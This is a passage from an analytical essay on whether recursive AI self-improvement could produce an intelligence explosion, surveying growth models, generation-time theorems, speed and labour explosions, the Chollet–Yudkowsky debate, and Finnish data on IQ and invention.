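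dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Equivalently, the returns to research, r = λ/β, must be above 1.

The ratio r measures how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, research labour also doubles 1.2 times, which is more than the one doubling of effort that produced the gain, so growth accelerates. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and p is 0.8. Each doubling of effort then produces only three-quarters of the next doubling, and growth slows down.

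The symbol r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent that this report calls p, while Tadepalli uses it for ratios such as λ/β. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but away from the threshold they usually have different values. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, p is 1.3 and Tadepalli's r is 2.

Tadepalli has a good reason to prefer ratios. Technology has no natural units, so estimates of the separate exponents depend on the chosen scale. If researchers measured efficiency by its square, a p of 1.3 would become 1.15, but r would still be 2.

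#### Is this a model of intelligence?

In this model, A is efficiency, or how much research work AI does with a given amount of compute. As A grows, the AI researchers become more numerous or faster, but no smarter. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent, and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion is still an important gap. So the best-developed growth models don't include a law that smarter agents build smarter agents. They show that feedback could accelerate progress even if no system ever built one smarter than itself, provided that the systems can already do all the work of research.

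That proviso is demanding, and Tadepalli drops it. In his model, AI research requires many different tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Better technology lets AI do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and also lets it do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck that even unlimited AI labour on the other tasks can't remove. If only the share of tasks grows, the fixed stock of compute is spread ever more thinly. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and the share of tasks.

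In this model some tasks always remain for humans, but an explosion can still happen if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. The argument therefore again needs a premise about increasing capability, though a different one from Staniford's. AI systems must keep taking over enough of the tasks they couldn't do before with each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency condition is barely above 1, with a wide range on both sides.

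The formula p = 1 + λ − β also assumes that λ stays constant however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. A constant λ would let a large enough team make progress as fast as it likes, but no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Training runs are also limited by sequential steps, since many calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

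Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort can usefully go on at once, and lets technology raise it. There are three possible results:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard model's explosion goes ahead.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

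Past data may not distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks the shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so the limit would have had little effect on past growth. An r above 1 would then be necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

Other models add feedback from outside AI software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), advances in one field of research help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. The combined strength of these feedback loops has to overcome diminishing returns, so feedback from AI software could be too weak on its own and still contribute to an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that if laboratories learn enough from one another's improvements, progress can feed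 on itself across the industry even if it would die away within each laboratory separately.

### Faster than exponential, but without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential when p is 1, but any p above 1, even 1.001, makes A infinite in a finite time (a singularity). Ord shows that this sharp jump comes from the choice of equation. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) and asks which functions produce a singularity.

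If capability A rises at speed f(A), a small rise dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. There is a singularity if the integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, and no singularity if it is infinite. He also requires f(A) to be positive at every level from A₀ upwards, since otherwise progress could stop partway.

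For p = 1.5 and k = 1, the integral from A = 1 is 2, so the table's last column ends after two years. For p = 1, the integral is infinite.

Growth is faster than exponential whenever f(A)/A rises without limit, which is a weaker condition than the one for blow-up in finite time. Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises so slowly that the blow-up integral is infinite. A therefore grows doubly exponentially. If it starts at about 2.7, it is about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three, but it is finite at every moment.

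A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier favoured this form for a similar reason. Ord grants that the range of such functions is narrow and that a small amount of duplication or fishing-out could push growth out of it.

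So a rising growth rate does not necessarily lead to a singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but would not reach infinity in finite time.

### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it matters more than anything else for whether growth can be singular.

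Nuclear fission, which Good's "critical size" recalled, shows how much this time matters. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to fewer than one other, and the reaction would have died out. In a pile with the same factor of 1.0006 from immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

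If every generation of AI takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however large the gains, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous model dA/dt = A², for example, A starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead come once a year, and each equals A², then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. The same is true if the delay between generations shrinks but can't fall below some positive minimum.

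Ord then lets the generation time change from cycle to cycle and proves a theorem. Growth has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up without limit, which is the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the first, only finitely many cycles finish by any given date, and without the second, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many cycles. Together they are sufficient, because infinitely many cycles finish by a fixed date and their combined gains carry capability past every level. Beyond that, the size of each gain doesn't matter.

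If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is two years. A fixed gain of one unit per cycle is then enough for a singularity, and so is a gain of 1/n units in the nth cycle. (The harmonic series that Yampolskiy used against Walsh has this form.) But if the cycles take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, and no pattern of gains produces a singularity.

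A singularity doesn't require smarter systems to make larger improvements, in absolute or percentage terms. Constant or even shrinking gains can be enough if the cycles shorten fast enough. Otherwise, no law of intelligence, even one far stronger than Staniford's, can produce a singularity. Shortening the cycles is a matter of speed, as in Ray Solomonoff's argument that faster computers would design their successors sooner.

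Still, the theorem is not a test for whether superintelligence arrives quickly. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the boundary is, but working out the times shows that it may matter little for reaching a finite target. In the first example, the nth cycle takes 1/n years, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but starting from A = 1, the fourth cycle ends after 25 months with A at a number 620 digits long. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to A. There is a singularity, but it comes after about 101 years, and A takes about 63 years to reach 100 times its starting level. The first example is therefore much more worrying for anyone concerned about a sudden rise far beyond human intelligence, even though it has no singularity.

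The theorem also allows cycle times that nobody could achieve. If the first cycle took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the 60th would take less than a ten-billionth of a second. Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements do have very short cycles. For example, an AI system may take seconds to rewrite the software that organises its own work. But Ord expects the gains from such improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the initial training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

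Burtsev found a similar limit with a different model, in which an improvement speeds up research only after a delay. The model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares the research gain from better AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder. This number is closely related to r. When it is above 1, a small extra gain produces a larger one in the next cycle, and when it is below 1, the gain dies away. But the delay limits how fast gains can grow. If the reproduction number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, no matter how much compute or how many researchers a company adds.

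Burtsev also notes that more compute, money or human effort can make AI advance faster without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is not in itself evidence of self-amplification. Slow progress does not rule it out either, because amplification just above the threshold is at first too gradual to notice.

### The choice of scale

"Proportionate" gains make sense only on a numerical scale, and the numbers for intelligence are partly a matter of convention. In chess, the most familiar case, players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points.

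In a 2018 blog post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used chess to argue against Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Over more than thirty years, computers' Elo ratings rose almost linearly while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's design skill will grow only linearly as its intelligence grows exponentially. CITP calculated that if the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

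Ord points out that Elo ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gain of 400 points always multiplies strength by ten. Going from 2,000 to 2,400 raises a player's Elo by 20%, and going from 3,000 to 3,400 raises it by only 13%, but both make the player's odds against any fixed opponent ten times better. Progress that is linear in Elo is therefore exponential in strength, and both descriptions are equally correct.

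This refutes the argument from the shape of the chess graph, but the worry behind it remains. Whatever scale we use, each further improvement in machine design might need much more computing, and then progress would be slow in calendar time too. We can't learn from the chess record whether that is so, because people improved the chess programs, using faster and faster computers, and the programs didn't design their successors.

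The same problem affects the proportionality thesis. In the earlier example, machines gained 10% per generation and went from 100 to over 10,000 in 49 generations. If we measure the same machines by the natural logarithm of their scores, the first gain is about 2% and the last about 1%. The thesis is true of these machines on one scale and false on the other, so anyone who asserts or denies it has to name the scale. The number of generations and years it takes to reach a particular ability, such as proving a given theorem, doesn't depend on the scale.

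Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. But taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does, and shows that switching between similar measures never creates or removes a singularity.

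Measures that aren't similar can be misleading. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake could go to infinity on a particular date because its success rate reached 100%, without its intelligence becoming infinite. Ord makes the same point about the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind METR uses, but the system might still be poor at other things, such as learning from few examples.

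### How growth would level off, and what measurements can show

All these models describe what happens as capability or time goes to infinity, but a real process would eventually stop following the curve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI could develop beyond the human level, notes that self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, which ends in a singularity, but that growth typically slows long before then, resulting in an S-shaped curve.

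Ord suggests that the slowing could come in two stages. At first, human researchers improve AI at an exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speeds and growth is faster than exponential. Growth then slows as generation times approach their minimum. If each cycle still improves capability by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than when humans did the research. If each cycle adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

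The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord mentions that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could impose a lower limit, and that the starting system could lead to a dead end. Burtsev reaches a similar result with an equation in which improvements get harder near the limits of a given approach to AI. The reproduction number falls towards zero near those limits, so the period of self-amplification ends, although a new approach could start another.

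It is hard to tell from inside a process where it is on such a path. Two AI industries could both have had p at 1.2 so far, yet next year p could fall to 0.5 in one and stay at 1.2 in the other. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels already reached, and returns can strengthen or level off after that. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

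He treats an exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He recommends also looking at how the exponent has been changing and at how far and how fast generation times can fall, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. Another difficulty is that small differences in p near 1 lead to completely different long-run behaviour, and present measures of AI capability are much too rough to detect those differences.

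The problem is smaller for the bounded premise, because forecasting a hundredfold rise in capability requires knowing how returns and generation times behave only over that range. Small errors in p also matter less there. With k at 1 per year, a hundredfold rise takes 5.8 years if p is 0.9 and 3.7 years if p is 1.1, even though only the second case has a singularity. But most of that range is beyond any system that researchers have measured, so forecasters have to assume that the pattern seen so far will continue.

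## Could speed, numbers and tools replace greater intelligence?

In the simplest growth models, AI researchers become faster or more numerous but never smarter, and progress can still speed up further progress. If these models are right, explosive progress might not require a law that smarter agents build smarter agents. Some critics go further and doubt that any single designer's intelligence matters much, because people have always designed machines in large groups, with the help of earlier machines.

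### Faster researchers

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that AI systems as capable as those people then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. But they run on computers, so afterwards they think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. Computing speed would therefore pass every finite level within four years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4). In *The Singularity*, Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because he doesn't count a system as more intelligent if it has only become faster.

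Writers usually trace the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, though the series of halving times comes from a web essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used different figures and relied on the number of researchers as well as faster progress in computing. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. If AI systems matched the total capacity of the human computer scientists, the research community would double and the cost would halve in two years. The same budget would then buy more AI systems, which would make computing cheaper still.

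Let c be the size of the research community, counting the human one as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff's equations are:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

He chose the constant A (about 0.17) so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. If R is 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, and c becomes infinite after about 11 years. It takes less than five years with ten times that budget, and between 21 and 22 years with a tenth of it. So a hundredfold difference in spending changes the time by a factor of less than five.

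Solomonoff expected the equations to break down before c became infinite, but he thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers in a single year.

This can happen without anyone getting smarter. Instead of the law of intelligence, the argument assumes that a given amount of research always brings the same percentage improvement, however advanced the technology already is. The next step only has to stay equally hard, rather than get easier as Staniford's law says.

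Each doubling can even be somewhat harder than the last. In the two-year version, suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.1 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes three times as much, each doubling takes longer than the last. So for progress to keep speeding up, the work per doubling has to rise less than twofold each time, which means the returns to research must be above 1.

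Speed doesn't have to grow exponentially either, as the roboticist Hans Moravec showed in later work that Ord describes. Suppose every generation of machines takes the same amount of thinking to design. A speed explosion still happens if speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times as fast, but not if speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that they are 10 and 20 times as fast.

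Yudkowsky posted his version to a mailing list in 1996 and said it didn't require "enhanced smartness". The economist Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not smartness. He also asked for a better argument that computer power would double every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the faster researchers experience them.

Another subscriber, William Kitchen (1996), writing under the same subject line, thought that smartness was irrelevant, since researchers who start at the human level could produce a speed explosion through speed alone. But Kitchen also doubted that each doubling of speed would take two subjective years. Engineers already designed computers with simulators, compilers and layout software that ran on the latest machines, and there were many more engineers than a few decades earlier. Kitchen therefore attributed the regular doublings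 to a growing research effort. If that effort doubled every two years, each doubling of speed took twice as much work as the last, and handing the research to AI would bring steady exponential growth instead of an explosion. Kitchen expected something like this, possibly with a shorter doubling time.

Yudkowsky soon rejected the scenario as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he says that it "does not describe a plausible situation", partly because nothing justifies assuming that the doublings continue forever. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback.

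Faster researchers also have to wait for things that don't speed up with them. Suppose that six months of the original two-year doubling time go into manufacturing, which never gets faster. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 months and so on, but never less than six. Like any minimum generation time, this rules out a singularity, but computers still become a thousand times faster in eight years, compared with 20 at the old pace. Information can be a bottleneck too. Hutter points out that if an agent speeds up and its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each observation, but there may be a limit to what it can achieve by thinking about limited information.

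Speed and intelligence can also rise together. Chalmers imagines machines that each take two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise in intelligence would take about four years, instead of 98 years at constant speed. The growth in speed only shortens the process, and the rise in intelligence still depends on the bounded premise.

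### More researchers

Solomonoff's research community grew because computing became cheaper. Better software can also make a community of AI researchers grow, by letting existing chips run more of them. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. If the researchers find a way to halve the computing that each of them needs, the same chips can run 20,000. After ten such discoveries, they can run more than ten million. The extra copies cost little to make. As Solomonoff pointed out, training the first very intelligent machine is expensive, but its memory can then be copied straight into the next one.

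This is Ord's efficiency or labour explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour available from AI models is already growing more than twentyfold per year. The human research workforce can't grow anywhere near that fast, so if AI labour could fully replace human researchers, it would soon make up nearly all of the research effort.

But a larger workforce isn't the same as a smarter researcher. Hutter observes that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than their members, but he says it isn't obvious how this scales to ever-larger groups. He also sees no clear correlation between the number of individuals making a decision and its intelligence.

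Solomonoff was more optimistic about machines. In an afterthought to his paper, he wrote that two scientists working mostly independently are about twice as productive as one, but that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive. Scientists have to put their ideas into words, whereas the parts of a machine could share theirs in full detail. He preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room. If he was right, extra computing power adds more to productivity in one large system than in many separate copies. But such a system would arguably be a more intelligent agent rather than only a larger workforce.

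### Three feedback loops

Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible if the amount of computing stays fixed, even with better algorithms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research group Forethought, are less sceptical about software but also consider what happens if AI increases the supply of computing. They distinguish three feedback loops:

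- In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the way models use computing.
- In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that the same factories make better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so that there are more chips.

Better chips and more chips both let more AI researchers run at once. The table gives the report's estimates for each loop once AI has taken over the work. The percentages are for progress that keeps accelerating without help from the other loops.

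| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train new models | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

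Davidson and colleagues stress that these numbers, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation, are very rough. They expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is done entirely on computers and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and chip production also requires advanced robots.

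They consider the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, so growth is exponential even without new ideas or any increase in design capacity. Any improvement in the robots' design makes growth faster than exponential, provided that raw materials don't become too hard to extract.

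The loops can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. In one of their scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for industry. In another, the explosion begins only once all three loops are running. It starts no faster than AI progress in 2020–2024 but eventually reaches doubling times of months or less. They think it very unlikely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months.

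These estimates are of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. To translate effective compute into intelligence, the report relies on a recent pattern in which each thousandfold increase has brought a gain about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A trillionfold improvement in software would then bring about four such gains. This route therefore leads to smarter systems through a link between resources and capability, not through smarter designers finding better designs. The pattern would have to continue far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it.

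### A designer made of people and tools

All of these routes start with AI systems that can do a human researcher's job. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that better minds wouldn't change much. He thought our ability to design AI lies mainly in "our external, collective tools" rather than in our brains. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement takes place at the level of human civilization as a whole rather than of individuals, and mostly agrees.

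In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that people have always used the latest tools to build the next ones. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gave the chipmaker Intel as an example of a superintelligence that improves itself. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, and faster chips allow better simulations and design software, which help the engineers design the next chips. This is a direct feedback loop, but Intel's growth slowed as the company became larger.

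But Intel is a weak test because its engineers' brains stayed the same. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) thinks that if the engineers had been stuck with ten-year-old computers, Intel's progress would have slowed, but not nearly to its level of ten years earlier. If so, faster computers contributed only part of Intel's progress, and the loop could become much stronger once computers could also do the engineers' work.

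*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 blog debate in which the economist Hanson looked for a historical case of a small team trying to improve its own tools. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to make still better tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

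Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team, or a single AI, would be cut off from most of them. Yudkowsky replied that the important difference is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people work but didn't change the designers themselves. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that an AI could find the thousands of small insights alone. A company running millions of copies of an AI, however, might have a large community of its own.

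### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) responds to an essay in which Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and said that human intelligence is specialised in being human. Yudkowsky objects that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without regularities, and ours has many. If a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times, it is sensible to expect heads about two-thirds of the time, and the same rule works for coins with other biases. Human intelligence is general enough to work on the Moon, where humans didn't evolve. This answers Chollet, because the explosion argument requires only systems that are good at solving problems in the actual world.

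Chollet also argued that a better brain is not enough, just as speeding up the conveyor belt is not enough to raise a factory's output. In his view, intelligence has to develop together with a body and an environment, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, but says this doesn't mean the mind needs a lot of it or takes long to acquire it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players after three days.

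Chollet also argues that if intelligence gave people power over their circumstances, those with exceptionally high IQs would solve major outstanding problems, and that they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the achievements of geniuses about a system that differs from us by that much. Similarly, nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzees that humans would never reach the Moon.

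Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling, and guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, but without doing any new physics or biology experiments, they might make progress 50 times as fast. The number is only an intuition, but it shows how the environment can greatly slow researchers without cancelling the benefit of faster thought.

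The main disagreement is about whether a single AI could go much further than civilization in designing AI. Chollet argues that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than a human. He expects civilization to do it, perhaps over centuries, and says the resulting AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes no single system can go much further than civilization on a problem that civilization has worked hard on. Computers have already done so in chess and Go, so Chollet has to explain why designing AI is different.

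AlphaGo Zero may be weaker evidence about AI design than Yudkowsky suggests, because a Go program can play millions of games quickly, each with a clear winner, whereas AI researchers may have to spend months training a model to learn whether an idea works. Ord makes the related point that recent AI systems have learned a great deal from tasks where software can check the answer and may improve less where it can't. However, much of AI research does consist of writing programs and measuring how well they perform.

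Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human minds combine inefficiently. The example counts against Chollet's confidence in collective intelligence, but it is just as much a problem for anyone who expects numbers to replace intelligence. The copies argument works only if research is easier to divide up than a chess game, or if AI copies work together much better than people do.

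Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems, such as military empires, investments and science, are common, and that bottlenecks always keep their progress linear or make it level off. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that some feedback loops, such as the one between neutrons in a nuclear weapon, are vastly faster than others. But he broadly agrees that science has made only linear progress in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to find within a single AI, but he doesn't defend that explanation in his reply.

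An explosion could still happen if the designer is civilization as a whole. Hanson says in *When Is "Soon"?* that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence is coming and will matter a lot, but disagreed about whether one machine in a basement might become powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson does expect dramatic growth. Hutter reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, and that it might double every month or even every week after superhuman machines arrive. None of the earlier accelerations required individuals more intelligent than those who came before.

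Vinding accepts that the question is whether the economy can explode, and recent growth trends make him sceptical. He argues that even a million times as many software designers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. AI and robots would have to overcome the same shortages in Davidson and colleagues' chip production loop, so the two sides largely agree on what an explosion would involve but disagree about how likely it is.

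### What has to take the place of the law

A speed explosion can happen only if research doesn't get harder too quickly and manufacturing and experiments speed up along with thought. An explosion in the number of researchers requires AI systems that can do all the work of research and divide it efficiently among many copies. If progress depends on a whole civilization and its tools, AI and robots must also take over most of the other work that goes into better AI, from chip design to mining, or the slowest part will limit the rest.

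None of this guarantees superintelligence. A million researchers of human intelligence, each thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, still have only human intelligence. To produce superintelligence, they must be able to design systems far more intelligent than humans, given enough time, colleagues and computing. This assumption isn't trivially true, since a million very fast chimpanzees would presumably never design a computer. But it concerns designers at one level of intelligence, so it doesn't require each smarter generation to find the next step easier. The evolution of human intelligence without a designer gives the assumption some support.

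## Does the premise rest on a single data point?

Staniford complained that the idea of an intelligence explosion extrapolates from less than one data point. Whether that count is fair depends on what we count. At least three kinds of observation could bear on the premise:

- Self-surpassing: a generation of designers builds something more intelligent than itself.
- Differences between designers: agents of unequal intelligence work on similar design problems, and the more intelligent ones do better or worse.
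- Growth trends: some ability or output rises over a long period, speeding up or slowing down as it goes.

Staniford counted only cases where a designer built something smarter than itself, and there were none when the Sixty Story Robot blogger quoted the objection in 2011. One case would show that the series can start, but we need to compare designers of different intelligence to learn how design capacity changes as intelligence rises. A growth trend can show how hard successive improvements were, but it is evidence about smarter designers only if the designers got smarter during that period.

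We also see only what an agent has built, not the most it could build. Nobody had built a working computer by 1800, although people's brains were much the same then as in 1950. A poor record is therefore weak evidence of low capacity. Today's AI systems add evidence, but the older evidence comes from human inventors, fossils and economic history.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers one observation in defence of the proportionality thesis. He considers the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person relatively small, yet Turing's work led to a computer while the average person's led to nothing of importance. If small differences between designers bring large differences in what they design, a 10% gain in intelligence could bring a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

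The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls this the observational argument and objects that it rests on a single point on a curve. Sceptics deny that proportionality will keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement, not that it held at some moment in the history of AI. Thorstad adds that Chalmers chose a favourable moment, because the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made.

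A single comparison between two people is compatible with very different outcomes. Suppose an average person scores 100 on some intelligence scale and Turing scores 150, and each could build a machine at most 10% more intelligent than themselves, so 110 and 165. These numbers fit the proportionality thesis, but they fit equally well if no agent, however intelligent, can build a machine above 165. A series of machines can pass 10,000 if the thesis holds, but ends at 165 if there is such a limit.

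Thorstad also objects that Chalmers has switched from intelligence to design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If Chalmers instead treats design capacity as the self-amplifying capacity G, the example has to show that a small difference in G between people led to a large difference in G between their machines. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all, and Turing's achievements are a good reason to think the gap in G between Turing and other people was large.

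Both objections succeed in showing that the example is not good evidence for proportionality. They are less effective against the weak premise that a more intelligent designer has a greater design capacity, even if only slightly. Some people are clearly much better designers than others, but whether intelligence is part of the reason is an open question. Answering it requires data on many people whose intelligence was measured separately from their inventions.

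### Do more intelligent people invent more?

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) had such a sample in *The Social Origins of Inventors*. They linked Finnish population records to European Patent Office applications and to the intelligence tests that conscripts take, usually around age 20. The sample was about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754, or about 1.4%, were inventors. (Women don't have to do military service in Finland, so the researchers had no scores for them.) They relied on the visuospatial part of the test, which resembles the puzzle test Raven's Progressive Matrices, because specialists consider it less dependent on upbringing than the verbal and arithmetic parts.

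Men at the very top of the IQ distribution were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle, according to VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, a summary by the same researchers. The relationship also grew steeper towards the top. It remained when they compared brothers close in age, which removes much of the influence of family background. They estimated that the probability of inventing would have been 183% higher if every man had been in the top tenth for IQ, but only about 30% higher if every man's father had been in the top tenth for income.

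*The social origins of inventors* (2017), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the study, quotes another result, in which IQ accounted for 66% of the variation that the statistical model captured and parents' education for 16%. These shares depend on which variables the model includes. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary version of the study, reported that a man's own education accounted for 81.7% and IQ for 16.8%. The two results are compatible if intelligent men invent more partly because they stay in education longer. The researchers did find that IQ was the most important factor in explaining how much education a man got.

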